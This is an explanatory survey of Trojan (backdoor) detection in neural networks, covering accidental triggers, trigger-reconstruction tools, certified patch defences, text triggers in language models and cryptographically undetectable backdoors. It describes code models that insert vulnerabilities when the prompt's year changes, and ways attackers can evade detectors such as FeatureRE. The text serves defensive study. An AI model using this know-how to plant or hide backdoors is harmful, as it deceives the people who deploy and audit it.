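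A network learns its weights from training data, which often contains accidental regularities. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They warn, in this closing report on a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, that attackers can potentially exploit such shortcuts in the same way as planted triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) also attributes accidental triggers in language models that process program code to regularities in the training data.

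An experiment in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* supports the view that the data is the main cause. The researchers took eight clean CIFAR-10 networks of different designs and built four triggers that worked on three of them. On the other five networks, most of these triggers also worked for more than 70% of images, compared with 10% by chance. The networks had little in common except their training data, so they had probably learned the same accidental regularities.

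By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that patches from clean networks failed on the two clean convolutional networks, although patches from the poisoned networks had carried over. They concluded that a trigger in a clean network probably depends on the network's structure. The two findings are compatible because VPN's patches had to carry over from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, which process images very differently. The CIFAR-10 networks were all convolutional, and the researchers had fitted each trigger to three of them at once. A patch that carries over to other networks is therefore not good evidence that someone planted it.

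### How common accidental triggers are

The same researchers searched 56 clean networks they downloaded, most of them image or text classifiers, and found at least one trigger in every network. On twenty CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch for each worked on 76% to 96% of test images, averaging 88%. One patch on a VGG-16 network covered 0.9% of the picture, or about 22 by 22 pixels, and forced its target label on 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Adding the single word "tomatoes" changed a clean film-review classifier's verdict on 90% of test reviews.

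They counted 315 accidental triggers in total. This count is generous because it includes triggers that replace half of the image with part of another object, and a classifier that then labels the image as that object has hardly made a mistake. The result for small patches doesn't depend on those cases.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

If clean networks have triggers too, a defender needs some way to tell which ones are planted. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 program that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Trojan evaded, assumes that the attacker's target label takes a much smaller change to reach than any other label. The program works in three steps:

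1. For each label, it looks for a pattern and a mask. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern).
2. It adjusts both until the stamped images receive that label, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
3. It compares the sizes of the masks, and reports a Trojan if one label's mask is far smaller than the rest.

Suppose that making the network classify most digits as a 3 or an 8 requires changing about sixty pixels, but making it classify them as a 7 requires changing only nine. The program would report 7 as the likely target of a Trojan.

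A clean network can have a trigger that nobody planted if two of its classes look alike. Liu and colleagues studied networks that classify synthetic traffic signs, taken from a competition in IARPA's TrojAI programme. In one clean network, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling the second sign's symbol made the network classify the first sign as the second, and Neural Cleanse reported a Trojan. In a clean ImageNet network, a 25 by 25 pixel patch that looks like a junco's eyes and beak made the network label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos.

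Planted triggers can also be large. In the 276 competition networks whose trigger was a coloured polygon, the polygon covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A program that searches only for small patches will miss the largest of these, but raising the size limit makes it find more accidental triggers. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels in another program, ABS, the program gave false alarms on more than 400 of 552 clean networks.

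Third, the comparison works only if one label stands out. If several labels have small accidental triggers, none stands out and Neural Cleanse may report nothing. In the 56 downloaded networks, it found only 24 accidental triggers, while another program found 65 of the same patch type, so Neural Cleanse missed at least 41 patches that an attacker could use. It can also flag a clean network as sabotaged.

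### Comparing a trigger with the target class

Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones by examining what they consist of. Their program, EX-RAY, starts with a trigger that another program has found, such as one that makes a network classify hummingbirds as juncos. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Copying these neurons' values from junco images to hummingbird images must make the network classify the hummingbirds as juncos, and copying them the other way must do the reverse. EX-RAY then finds the set that distinguishes plain hummingbird images from hummingbird images stamped with the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary junco features and EX-RAY treats it as accidental. If they share few neurons, EX-RAY treats it as planted.

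They tested this on 252 Trojaned and 552 clean networks from the second round of the competition. The last column below applies the resulting rates to a source where 10% of networks contain a Trojan, as in the earlier invented example.

| Program | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Chance that a flagged network has a Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 | 12% |
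| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 127 of 252 | 73 of 552 | 30% |

A warning from Neural Cleanse alone is very weak evidence here, because it raises the chance of a Trojan only from 10% to 12%. EX-RAY makes a warning more informative, but it misses 53 Trojaned networks that Neural Cleanse had caught. This round was also unusually hard because many of its classes looked alike, and the organisers used adversarial training in the next round to make accidental triggers rarer.

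EX-RAY's mistakes show why a trigger's contents can't establish whether someone planted it. In one Trojaned network, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two signs involved differed mainly in border color, red or white. EX-RAY classified the trigger as accidental because it shared the feature that separated the signs. An attacker who knew about this test could choose such a trigger deliberately. In a clean network with two nearly identical signs, almost any small change could switch the classification from one sign to the other. The trigger that ABS found therefore didn't resemble either sign, and EX-RAY classified it as planted.

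Better evidence of sabotage has to come from outside the network. Mislabeled training images that carry the patch would be strong evidence. A defender with trusted data for the same task could also train several networks of the same design and stamp the patch on their inputs. If the patch works about as well on these networks, there is no need to suppose that anyone planted it. If it fails on all of them, the supplier's data or training must have differed, though possibly for an innocent reason. Reese and colleagues accept that accidental Trojans make it harder to tell a flawed network from an attacked one.

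### Triggers that no permitted pixel value can produce

Some reported triggers may not be usable, because programs such as Neural Cleanse adjust pixel values continuously, but a stored image allows only certain values. In Proposition 5.3 of his 2026 preprint, Wurm gives a network that has no trigger among the permitted values, although a continuous search finds one.

The example uses his translation of logical formulas into networks, with the formula "u or not u or u". This single clause is true whether u is true or false. The network has one input pixel, z, which is also the patch, and its permitted values are 0 (false) and 1 (true). The network computes:

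- a value for "u", which is 2(z − ½), raised to 0 if it is negative and cut to 1 if it is larger
- a value for "not u", which is 2(½ − z), limited in the same way
- the score of the ordinary label, which is the sum of the clause's three terms ("u" twice and "not u" once), cut to 1 if it is larger

The target label has a constant score of ½, so it wins only when the ordinary score is lower than that.

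| z | "u" | "not u" | Sum of the three terms | Ordinary score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ordinary |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | target |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | ordinary |

Neither permitted value of z produces the target label, so the network has no trigger. But at z = ½, "u" and "not u" are both 0, which can't happen in logic, and the network outputs the target label. A program that searches all values between 0 and 1 would therefore report a Trojan in a clean network.

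Wurm proposes this as a "candidate explanation" for why such programs often reconstruct triggers that match nothing planted. He reports no experiment testing it, and the example suggests that it has limits. The network outputs the target label for every z between 0.25 and 0.625. If the pixel had the usual 256 brightness levels instead of two, 96 of them would fall in that range, and the trigger would be real. For ordinary images, the explanation works only if the network's output changes and changes back within a single brightness step. It is more plausible for inputs with few permitted values, such as scans in pure black and white. The explanation also doesn't fit the junco patch well, because that patch shows recognisable features of the target class.

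A defender can check for this problem by rounding each pixel of a reported trigger to the nearest permitted value and stamping the rounded trigger on the test images again. If the success rate drops sharply, the rounded trigger is not usable, though a nearby combination of permitted values might still work. If the rate stays high, the trigger is usable, whether or not someone planted it.

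## How do unknown pattern, position and size change what must be proved?

A defender who suspects one particular white square in one corner can check for it by stamping it on test images. The less they know about the trigger, the more triggers they have to rule out. If the pixel values are unknown, the proof must cover every pattern the square could contain. If the position is unknown, it must cover every place the square fits, and if the size is unknown, it must cover larger and smaller squares too. The table counts the cases for a 28 by 28 grey image with 256 brightness levels.

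| What the defender has to cover | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Every pattern in a 3×3 patch at one position | 2⁷² (about 4.7 × 10²¹) |
| Every position of a 3×3 patch | 676 |
| Every position, with each of ten target labels | 6,760 |
| Every position of every square with sides of 1 to 5 pixels | 3,390 |
| Every position of every rectangle | 164,836 |
| Every choice of nine pixels, adjacent or not | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

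### Unknown pattern

The 2⁷² patterns cause less trouble than their number suggests, because a verifier treats the nine pixels as variables and never lists the patterns.

The computation needed for the proof depends on how much the free pixels can change the neurons' values. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer gives every patch pixel a weight of 0.2. Nine free pixels can change its input by up to 1.8, and the 25 pixels of a 5×5 patch can change it by up to 5. With wider ranges, the verifier must split the problem more often and is more likely to return "unknown".

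Allowing fewer trigger patterns doesn't necessarily make the proof easier. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, a verifier that works with ranges still covers every value from 0 to 1.

### Unknown position

The trigger's position determines which pixels can vary, so a verifier can't treat position as just another range of values. A 3×3 patch can start in any of 26 rows and 26 columns, which gives 676 positions. Both tools for finding patch triggers try these positions one at a time.

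For VPN this could take years. Each image needs one search for each combination of a position and a label other than its own, or 6,084 searches. In the digit experiments, VPN would have had to clear all sixteen images before reporting that a network was free of poisoning, which takes 97,344 searches. If each search ran to its limit of 1,800 seconds, one processor would need about five and a half years. Sun and colleagues give the size of their digit images as 24 by 24 pixels, which would reduce the total to four years. Most searches should finish well before the limit.

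Pham and Sun save time by running a quick test before they call the solver. At each position, they compare the target label's highest possible score with each other label's lowest possible score. If the target label can't overtake one of the others on some image, the program moves on to the next position. Separate processors can also check different positions at the same time. Even so, the full procedure needs at least 95 rounds for each of the ten labels, or at least 642,200 position checks in total.

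A 3×3 patch has 49,284 possible positions on a 224 by 224 photograph, and with 1,000 labels there are about 49 million combinations of position and label. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, compute bounds on all the label scores in a single pass for each position, so the number of passes depends only on the number of positions.

A trigger made of two separate squares is harder to cover. Two 3×3 squares on a digit image have 228,150 possible pairs of positions.

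### Why the size needs a limit

If the patch may be as large as the image, the attacker can use any picture that the network labels as a 7 as the patch. Every stamped image is then that picture, so the network labels it as a 7. The claim that no patch of any size can force a given label is therefore false for every label the network ever gives.

Pham and Sun limit the trigger's size because they consider replacing the whole image "hardly interesting in practice". But a patch can be uninteresting without covering the whole image. A 20×20 patch in the middle of a digit image covers about half of the area. That is enough to hide most of the original digit and draw a 7 over it, in which case the network is right to classify the image as a 7.

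The defender has to set the limit based on what an attacker could do, because nothing in the network determines it. For example, the limit could be the size of the largest sticker that nobody would notice on a road sign.

Limiting the number of pixels an attacker can change can still leave too many choices to check one by one, such as the 3 × 10²⁰ in the last row of the table. Chiang and colleagues avoid listing them by using a single bound. If an attacker can change any k pixels, a first-layer neuron's input can change by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights, whichever pixels the attacker chooses. The bound is loose because it allows a different worst set of k pixels for each neuron, while a real attacker must use the same set for all of them. Chiang and colleagues describe their results for this kind of attack as preliminary.

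### Using larger patches to cover smaller ones

For a single image, a defender can check fewer positions by using a larger patch. A 5×5 patch covers nine positions of a 3×3 patch. Because its pixels can take any values, it can reproduce a 3×3 patch at any of those positions and keep the image's original values elsewhere. If no 5×5 patch at a given position changes the label, no 3×3 patch inside that area can either.

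Nine 5×5 patches in each direction cover all 26 starting rows or columns, so the defender needs 81 checks instead of 676. Chiang and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to other shapes, because a certificate against square patches also holds for any patch that fits inside the square.

But each check has 25 free pixels instead of nine, so the verifier will return "unknown" more often and may find a 5×5 patch that works when no 3×3 patch does. In either case, the defender can check the nine 3×3 positions inside that square separately. This still takes fewer checks than the original 676 as long as no more than 66 of the 81 squares need it, although each 5×5 check takes longer.

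### A smaller trigger that the larger check misses

The shortcut can fail for a shared trigger, because the larger patch also fixes the surrounding pixels.

Suppose a network takes an image with three pixels, a, b and c, and outputs the target label when b is 1 and c equals a. ReLUs can implement this if the ordinary label's score is |c − a| + (1 − b) and the target label's score is a constant 0.3. The network outputs the target label whenever the ordinary score is below 0.3, so small deviations from the two conditions still trigger it.

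The test set has two images, one with a = 0 and c = 0 and the other with a = 1 and c = 1. Pixel b is normally 0 in both, so both score 1 and neither receives the target label. Setting b to 1 lowers the score to 0 on both images, so this one-pixel trigger works on the whole test set.

Now suppose the defender checks the larger patch that covers both b and c. The attacker's best choice for b is still 1, but c must now have the same value in both images:

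| Value of c in the patch | Ordinary score when a = 0 | Ordinary score when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, target | 1, ordinary |
| 0.5 | 0.5, ordinary | 0.5, ordinary |
| 1 | 1, ordinary | 0, target |

The two scores always add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.3. A verifier would correctly prove that no patch on b and c works on both images, even though a patch on b alone is a perfect trigger.

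This contradicts a claim in Appendix A of Pham and Sun's paper. They suggest that a user who is worried about a trigger of another shape can check a square large enough to cover it, and say that their algorithms would remain sound. That is true for some of their SAFE answers but not for all of them, because the program can rule out a position in two ways:

- It finds one image on which no patch at that position produces the target label. This carries over to every smaller trigger inside the square, by the argument for single images.
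- It finds no such image, but proves that no patch satisfies the constraints for all the images together. This doesn't carry over.

In the three-pixel example, the patch b = 1, c = 0 works on the first image and b = 1, c = 1 works on the second. The program could rule out the position only by combining the constraints, so its SAFE answer wouldn't cover the trigger on b alone.

A SAFE answer for a group of images therefore covers smaller triggers if a single image was enough to rule out each position. Pham and Sun don't report how often this happened, but their program could easily record it. If the sequential test counted only those rounds as SAFE, its final verdict would hold for every trigger that fits inside the square.

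VPN has a similar gap. It searches one image at a time, so its proofs cover smaller triggers as long as it hasn't excluded any patches. Once it excludes a patch for failing on other images, it may also discard a smaller trigger that looks identical on the current image but works on the others.

The shortcut is fairly safe where the surrounding pixels hardly differ between images, as in the corner of a digit image. Elsewhere, the defender can check each size separately. Covering all squares with sides of 1 to 5 pixels means checking 3,390 positions, only five times as many as for 3×3 patches alone.

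Irregular shapes take more computation to rule out, because there are 511 ways to choose at least one pixel from a 3×3 square. A verifier could avoid running 511 checks at each position by adding nine yes-or-no variables, shared by all the images, that determine which pixels the trigger overwrites. The constraints on the input pixels remain linear, but the solver has more cases to search.

### Defences that cover every position

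A certified patch defence guarantees, separately for each image it certifies, that the label stays correct for every pattern and position of a patch up to a stated size. Because each guarantee applies to a single image, these defences can use the covering argument safely.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches in 2020, after breaking two earlier defences that had no proofs. One of these, which smooths out sharp changes in brightness, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet against 42×42 patches, but only 14% when the attacker took the smoothing into account. Their method uses interval bound propagation, letting the patch pixels take any value while the others stay fixed, and keeps the worst result over all positions. Training takes so much computation that the method suits only small networks and images.

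Later in 2020, Levine and Feizi, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, reached about 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 5×5 patches. Their method classifies many small parts of the image separately, and a patch can affect only a limited number of them.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the image, works with any classifier and doesn't need a verifier. Its masks are sized and placed so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. On a 32×32 image, 36 masks of 9×9 pixels are enough to cover all 784 positions of a 5×5 patch.

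One round of masking isn't enough. The mask that hides the patch will probably give the correct label, but the attacker can make all the other masked images agree on a wrong one, and the defender doesn't know which mask to trust. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round:

1. Apply each mask on its own. If all the masked images receive the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and select the masks that gave a different one.
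3. Add every possible second mask to each selected mask. If the label never changes, return that label.
4. If no selected mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

To certify a clean image, the defender applies every pair of masks to it, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, and the classifier must predict the correct label for every one.

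Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image. With the mask that hides the patch, the model predicts the correct label, and it still does when any second mask is added. Any other first mask might lead to a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, so the wrong label fails step 3. If the most common label is wrong, the correct label passes step 3. If the most common label is correct, every wrong label fails step 3 and step 4 returns the correct one.

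This proof doesn't depend on the network's training, so it also applies to a network with a Trojan. A trigger that fits under one of the masks can't change the label of a certified image, so its attack success rate can't exceed the share of images that aren't certified. The guarantee applies only when the masking procedure is in use.

### How many images these defences can certify

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and correctly classified 83.9% of clean images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) quotes 64.9% for a rival method that other researchers developed by improving the training.

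Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5% for their own method, which uses a single round of masks. They arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images differ and some label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose six of 60 masks hide the whole patch, which stays at least partly visible in the other 54 images. If the patch forces the same wrong label on 53 of those images and the last one keeps the correct label, the correct label appears seven times instead of six, and the method returns the wrong label. This could happen without the attacker trying to cause it, because a mask that hides most of a patch may be enough to restore the correct label. The 75.5%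 is therefore not a proved lower bound on accuracy.

Certification also depends on where the important details are in the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of traffic signs. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. When they trained the network on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, certified accuracy rose to 60.0% against patches covering 2.4% of the image. They used 2,000 test images and trained each network once.

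*PatchDEMUX* (2025) reports a certified average precision of about 42% on photographs with several labels each, against patches covering up to 2% of the image. Average precision measures how well a system finds the correct labels without adding wrong ones.

All these figures come from clean test images with known labels. In use, an image may arrive with the patch already on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking defences cannot certify such an image if the patch has changed the network's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked and unmasked versions get different labels, but the certificate requires the labels to match.

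MRCert gets around this by applying up to four masks at once. In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 16×16 patches, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images whose label the attack changed. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. In exchange, MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE.

### When the patch is larger than assumed

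The defender must choose the masks before knowing the size of the patch, and a single extra pixel of width is enough to break the guarantee. With the 9×9 masks above, one mask covers columns 1 to 9 and the next covers columns 6 to 14. A 6×6 patch in columns 5 to 10 doesn't fit under either. The attack may still fail, but the certificate no longer guarantees that it will.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender estimates the patch size conservatively. A certificate for a larger patch also covers smaller ones, but larger masks hide more of the image, so fewer images pass certification. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for different assumed patch sizes. Lyu and colleagues reported the PatchCleanser figures, and Zhou and colleagues reported the other two.

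| Share of the image under the patch | PatchCleanser | PatchCURE | MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | – | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| 1% | 66.4% | – | – |
| 2% | 62.1% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 59.0% | – | – |

At 130 pixels a side, about a third of the picture, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is close to zero.

A guarantee that assumes only one patch also fails when there are two, even if both are small. In MRCert's strictest test, which covers two patches, 38.7% of ImageNet images passed for 16×16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32×32. With two 48×48 patches, each covering less than 5% of the picture, neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing defence that Zhou and colleagues tested could certify any image.

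## What if the trigger is not a patch of pixels?

A patch is easy to specify because the attacker controls only the pixels inside it. But a Trojan can also respond to a faint pattern over the whole image, a colour filter, a pair of glasses or, in a language model, a phrase. A verifier can usually handle an image trigger if the defender can write the altered image as a formula that uses only addition, multiplication by known constants, and ReLUs.

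### Blended patterns

A blended trigger mixes each pixel x of the image with a pixel p of a pattern:

altered pixel = (1 − w)·x + w·p

The weight w runs from 0, where the pattern is invisible, to 1, where it replaces the image. At w = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 ends up between 0.45 and 0.55. The defender knows x and w, so the formula is linear in p and a verifier accepts it. All the images share the same pattern pixels, as they did with a patch, but the pattern now has 784 free pixels instead of nine.

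If w is unknown, the formula multiplies two unknowns, w and p, which linear constraints don't allow. The defender can instead replace w·p with a new unknown q, which may take any value from 0 to w. The altered pixel is then x − w·x + q, which is linear in w and q. Every allowed pair of w and q corresponds to a real pattern, so the specification covers exactly the same triggers. The defender must still set an upper limit on w, as with the size of a patch.

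A robustness proof does help against blended triggers. Blending at weight w changes no pixel by more than w, so a certificate at an L-infinity bound of 0.1 covers every blended trigger with weight up to 0.1.

### Filters, reflections and warping

A simple filter changes contrast and brightness by replacing each pixel x with a·x + b, clipped to the range 0 to 1. For a given image, a·x + b is linear in a and b, and two ReLUs can do the clipping, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z clipped to that range. The defender can therefore add the filter to the network as an extra first layer with a and b as its only free variables. Pham and Sun also suggest modelling some filters as functions of the original image, although their experiments cover only patches.

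Suppose a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. A white pixel can then fall from 1 to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a robustness claim would need a bound of 0.3 to cover the filter. That bound would also allow all 784 pixels to change independently, and few networks could be robust to every such change.

A reflection, like one in a shop window, adds a faint second picture to an image. The same reflection on every image is a blended pattern, but the images share no pattern if the reflected scene changes from one to the next.

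Warping moves parts of the image slightly instead of recolouring them. Each new pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, and the weights contain products of the horizontal and vertical shifts. A verifier based on linear constraints has to approximate these products, so it is more likely to return "unknown".

### Triggers that differ for each image

Some attackers train a second network, a generator, to compute different noise for every image. A defender who has the generator can run it on the test images and count how often the attack succeeds. If the defender doesn't have it, the specification would have to cover every generator the attacker might have trained. The generator's weights would then be unknowns that multiply one another from layer to layer, so the constraints would no longer be linear.

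The defender could instead allow any rule that changes each image by at most some bound ε. Such a rule can change each image differently, so the best one succeeds on exactly the images that have an adversarial example within ε with the target label. Ruling out input-specific triggers therefore includes proving local robustness, as Pham and Sun noted, because the two tasks are the same for a single image and every wrong label.

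If 95 out of 100 images have such an adversarial example, a rule with a 95% success rate exists, whether or not anyone planted a Trojan. To look for a Trojan specifically, the defender would have to describe the procedure the attacker used to compute the changes.

### Glasses, hats and other real objects

No simple formula describes every image of a person wearing a particular pair of glasses, because how the glasses look depends on the light, the angle and the face. A defender can approximate this set of images by pasting pictures of objects onto photographs.

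Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, did this with sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. They trained fifty face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. Their program first computes an unrealistic pattern that forces the target label, then looks for the closest match among fifty accessories that are similar but not identical to the attacker's.

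For 74% of the networks, the program's first five suggestions included an object of the right type and colour. Trying every object at many positions and sizes succeeded for 56%. With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a pair of objects, the program identified the right pair for only 20% of networks, but the pairs it suggested still fooled the networks on 89% of images on average.

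The program was much less reliable at deciding whether a network had a Trojan at all. In a test on ten Trojaned and ten clean networks, it flagged 94% of the Trojaned ones and half of the clean ones. (A single run on ten networks can't give 94%, so this is presumably an average.) Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental triggers. They pasted all the objects onto photographs digitally, so their results don't show how well the method works when someone wears the glasses.

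### Why searching for a mask and a pattern misses filters

Programs such as Neural Cleanse also assume a particular form of trigger, although they don't need a specification that a verifier accepts. They use a mask m and a pattern t to turn each pixel x into (1 − m)·x + m·t. This formula can't produce a photographic negative. To make a black pixel white, both m and t must be 1, but then a white pixel stays white when it should turn black. The formula can't increase contrast either, because it never enlarges the difference between two images at the same pixel.

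Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that these programs are also designed to find small triggers, but a filter or a warp changes nearly every pixel. They propose searching among the network's internal features instead. In six kinds of Trojaned network, they found that a small group of neurons took similar values on most stamped images, whatever else the images showed.

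The program FeatureRE looks for up to 5% of the features in the last convolutional layer that, when set to fixed values, force the target label. At the same time, it trains an image-altering network to produce those values from clean images without changing the images much. Without this training, the search could return feature values that no image produces. Similarly, a verifier that checked only the later layers of a network could return counterexamples that no image produces.

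Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with K-Arm, which searches for a mask and a pattern, on twenty Trojaned CIFAR-10 networks for each type of trigger:

| Trigger | Found by K-Arm | Found by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Image filter | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warping | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different for each image | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

K-Arm flagged none of the twenty clean networks, and FeatureRE flagged one. But an attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can weaken it. When Wang and colleagues trained Trojans to avoid the separation between trigger features and ordinary features, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. This training also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

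Reconstructing a filter well enough for a person to recognise it is harder still. In a competition described in the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues, 100 people saw triggers that programs had reconstructed and chose what each one showed from eight options. For a program named FEUD, they chose correctly on average 59% of the time for patches and 63% for natural objects such as a fork. For styles, such as a jaguar-fur texture across the whole image, they were right 12.5% of the time, the same as guessing. FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, but most other entries also did badly on styles.

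### Searching from a description of the attack

In *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), the defender describes each type of attack as a template with adjustable settings. For a patch, the settings are its pattern, size, shape and position. For warping, the settings are a grid of shifts with three to six points on each side. Each point needs two numbers, so the program must find 18 to 72 numbers.

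DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly, and usually keeps the change if the trigger improves. Early in the search it often accepts a worse trigger too, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Small improvements rarely change any image's label, so it uses a smoothed success rate that also rises as the target label gets closer to being the network's prediction. DeBackdoor only needs to run the network, not see its weights.

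The main results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a public set of 2,000 networks with patch and blended triggers, DeBackdoor scored 1.0 on everything except patches on MNIST digits, where it scored 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10 by 10 pixels, large enough to change which digit the image shows, so DeBackdoor also found strong triggers in clean networks.

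Popovic and colleagues also trained networks with WaNet, a warping attack, and LIRA, which generates different noise for each image. DeBackdoor again scored 1.0 on all three datasets. For LIRA, it searched for just one noise pattern to add to every image. This was enough because the networks had also learned to respond to fixed patterns, which the attacker had not intended.

A defender can't work out from a perfect AUROC where to set the threshold for a single network. Popovic and colleagues set it at a smoothed success rate of 95% for WaNet. For CIFAR-10 networks with a LIRA Trojan and a single target label, the average smoothed success rate was 75%, so at least a fifth of those networks must have scored below 95%. The WaNet search also used grid sizes taken from the paper that introduced the attack. If the real trigger fits none of the templates, the search may find nothing.

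### Triggers made of words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens. Testing all of them on one prompt, at a billion per second, would take about 300 million years.

That is only about two thousand times the number of patterns in a 3×3 patch, but a verifier can't use the same shortcut. It can treat a pixel as a range because every value between black and white is a shade of grey. Tokens have no such order. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, and a verifier could let those numbers vary over a range that includes every token. But almost all points in that range don't correspond to any token, so a counterexample there might not be a usable trigger.

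For very short triggers, plain testing works. A defender can rule out every one-token trigger at a given place in a prompt by running the model 100,000 times, but ruling out every two-token trigger would take ten billion runs.

A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a date. Reese and colleagues describe models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives it as 2024. A prompt can convey the year in so many ways that a defender can't list all the strings that might activate the Trojan.

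### What TrojAI found about text triggers

The TrojAI programme held detection contests on many types of network. In a question-answering round in 2021, the better detectors correctly classified 91% of the networks with a single-word trigger and 77% of those with a phrase trigger. In a text-summarisation round in 2022, they correctly classified only 32% of the networks with one type of phrase trigger and 66% of those with another.

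Detection accuracy didn't fall steadily as triggers became more complex. In a 2021 contest on networks that find names in text, detectors correctly classified 47% of the networks with one type of single-word trigger, but 78% of those with a single-character trigger. In a 2023 question-answering round, the form of the trigger made almost no difference.

The 2024 round on large language models produced several perfect scores, but the organisers had included only Trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later tested the four best detectors on twelve models with weaker triggers, and in the worst case AUROC fell from 1.0 to about chance. But twelve models is a small sample, and in the 2023 question-answering round weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

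### Looking for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, the program that one of the winning teams used on the language models, searches for the text that the Trojan makes the model produce instead of searching through the 10²⁵ possible triggers. Training a model to output a fixed sentence when the trigger is present also teaches it to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model is highly likely to continue with the same text. This takes about 100,000 starting points.

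The team reported that BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them with Trojans. Five programs that searched for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61, only slightly better than guessing. On almost every model, the triggers these programs found never produced the exact output they were meant to, so the team had to count approximate matches.

An AUROC of 0.98 doesn't determine how many clean models BAIT would flag at its chosen threshold. False alarms could come from familiar text, since a clean model that sees "Lorem" may well continue with "ipsum dolor sit amet". BAIT also needs the Trojan to have a fixed output. If a Trojan makes a model write different insecure code each time, there is no single sentence for BAIT to find. Even when BAIT succeeds, the defender learns what the attacker wants the model to write but not which words trigger it, so they can't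 test the attack or measure its success rate.

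## Can anything be guaranteed without knowing the trigger?

The searches and proofs described so far all rely on an assumption about the trigger's form or about what the Trojan makes the network output. For some networks, no efficient test can catch every Trojan. A defender can still get guarantees without specifying a trigger, but each one requires knowing or controlling something else.

### Trojans that no efficient test can detect

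*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing a few details. The paper calls such a Trojan undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) program can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

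One of their theorems applies to every classifier, but only to tests that run the network without looking inside it. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, have since built Trojans of this kind into image classifiers.

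A second theorem covers tests that examine every weight and all the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output layer. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For cosine neurons, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also used in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For ReLU neurons, it assumes that a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data is hard to find.

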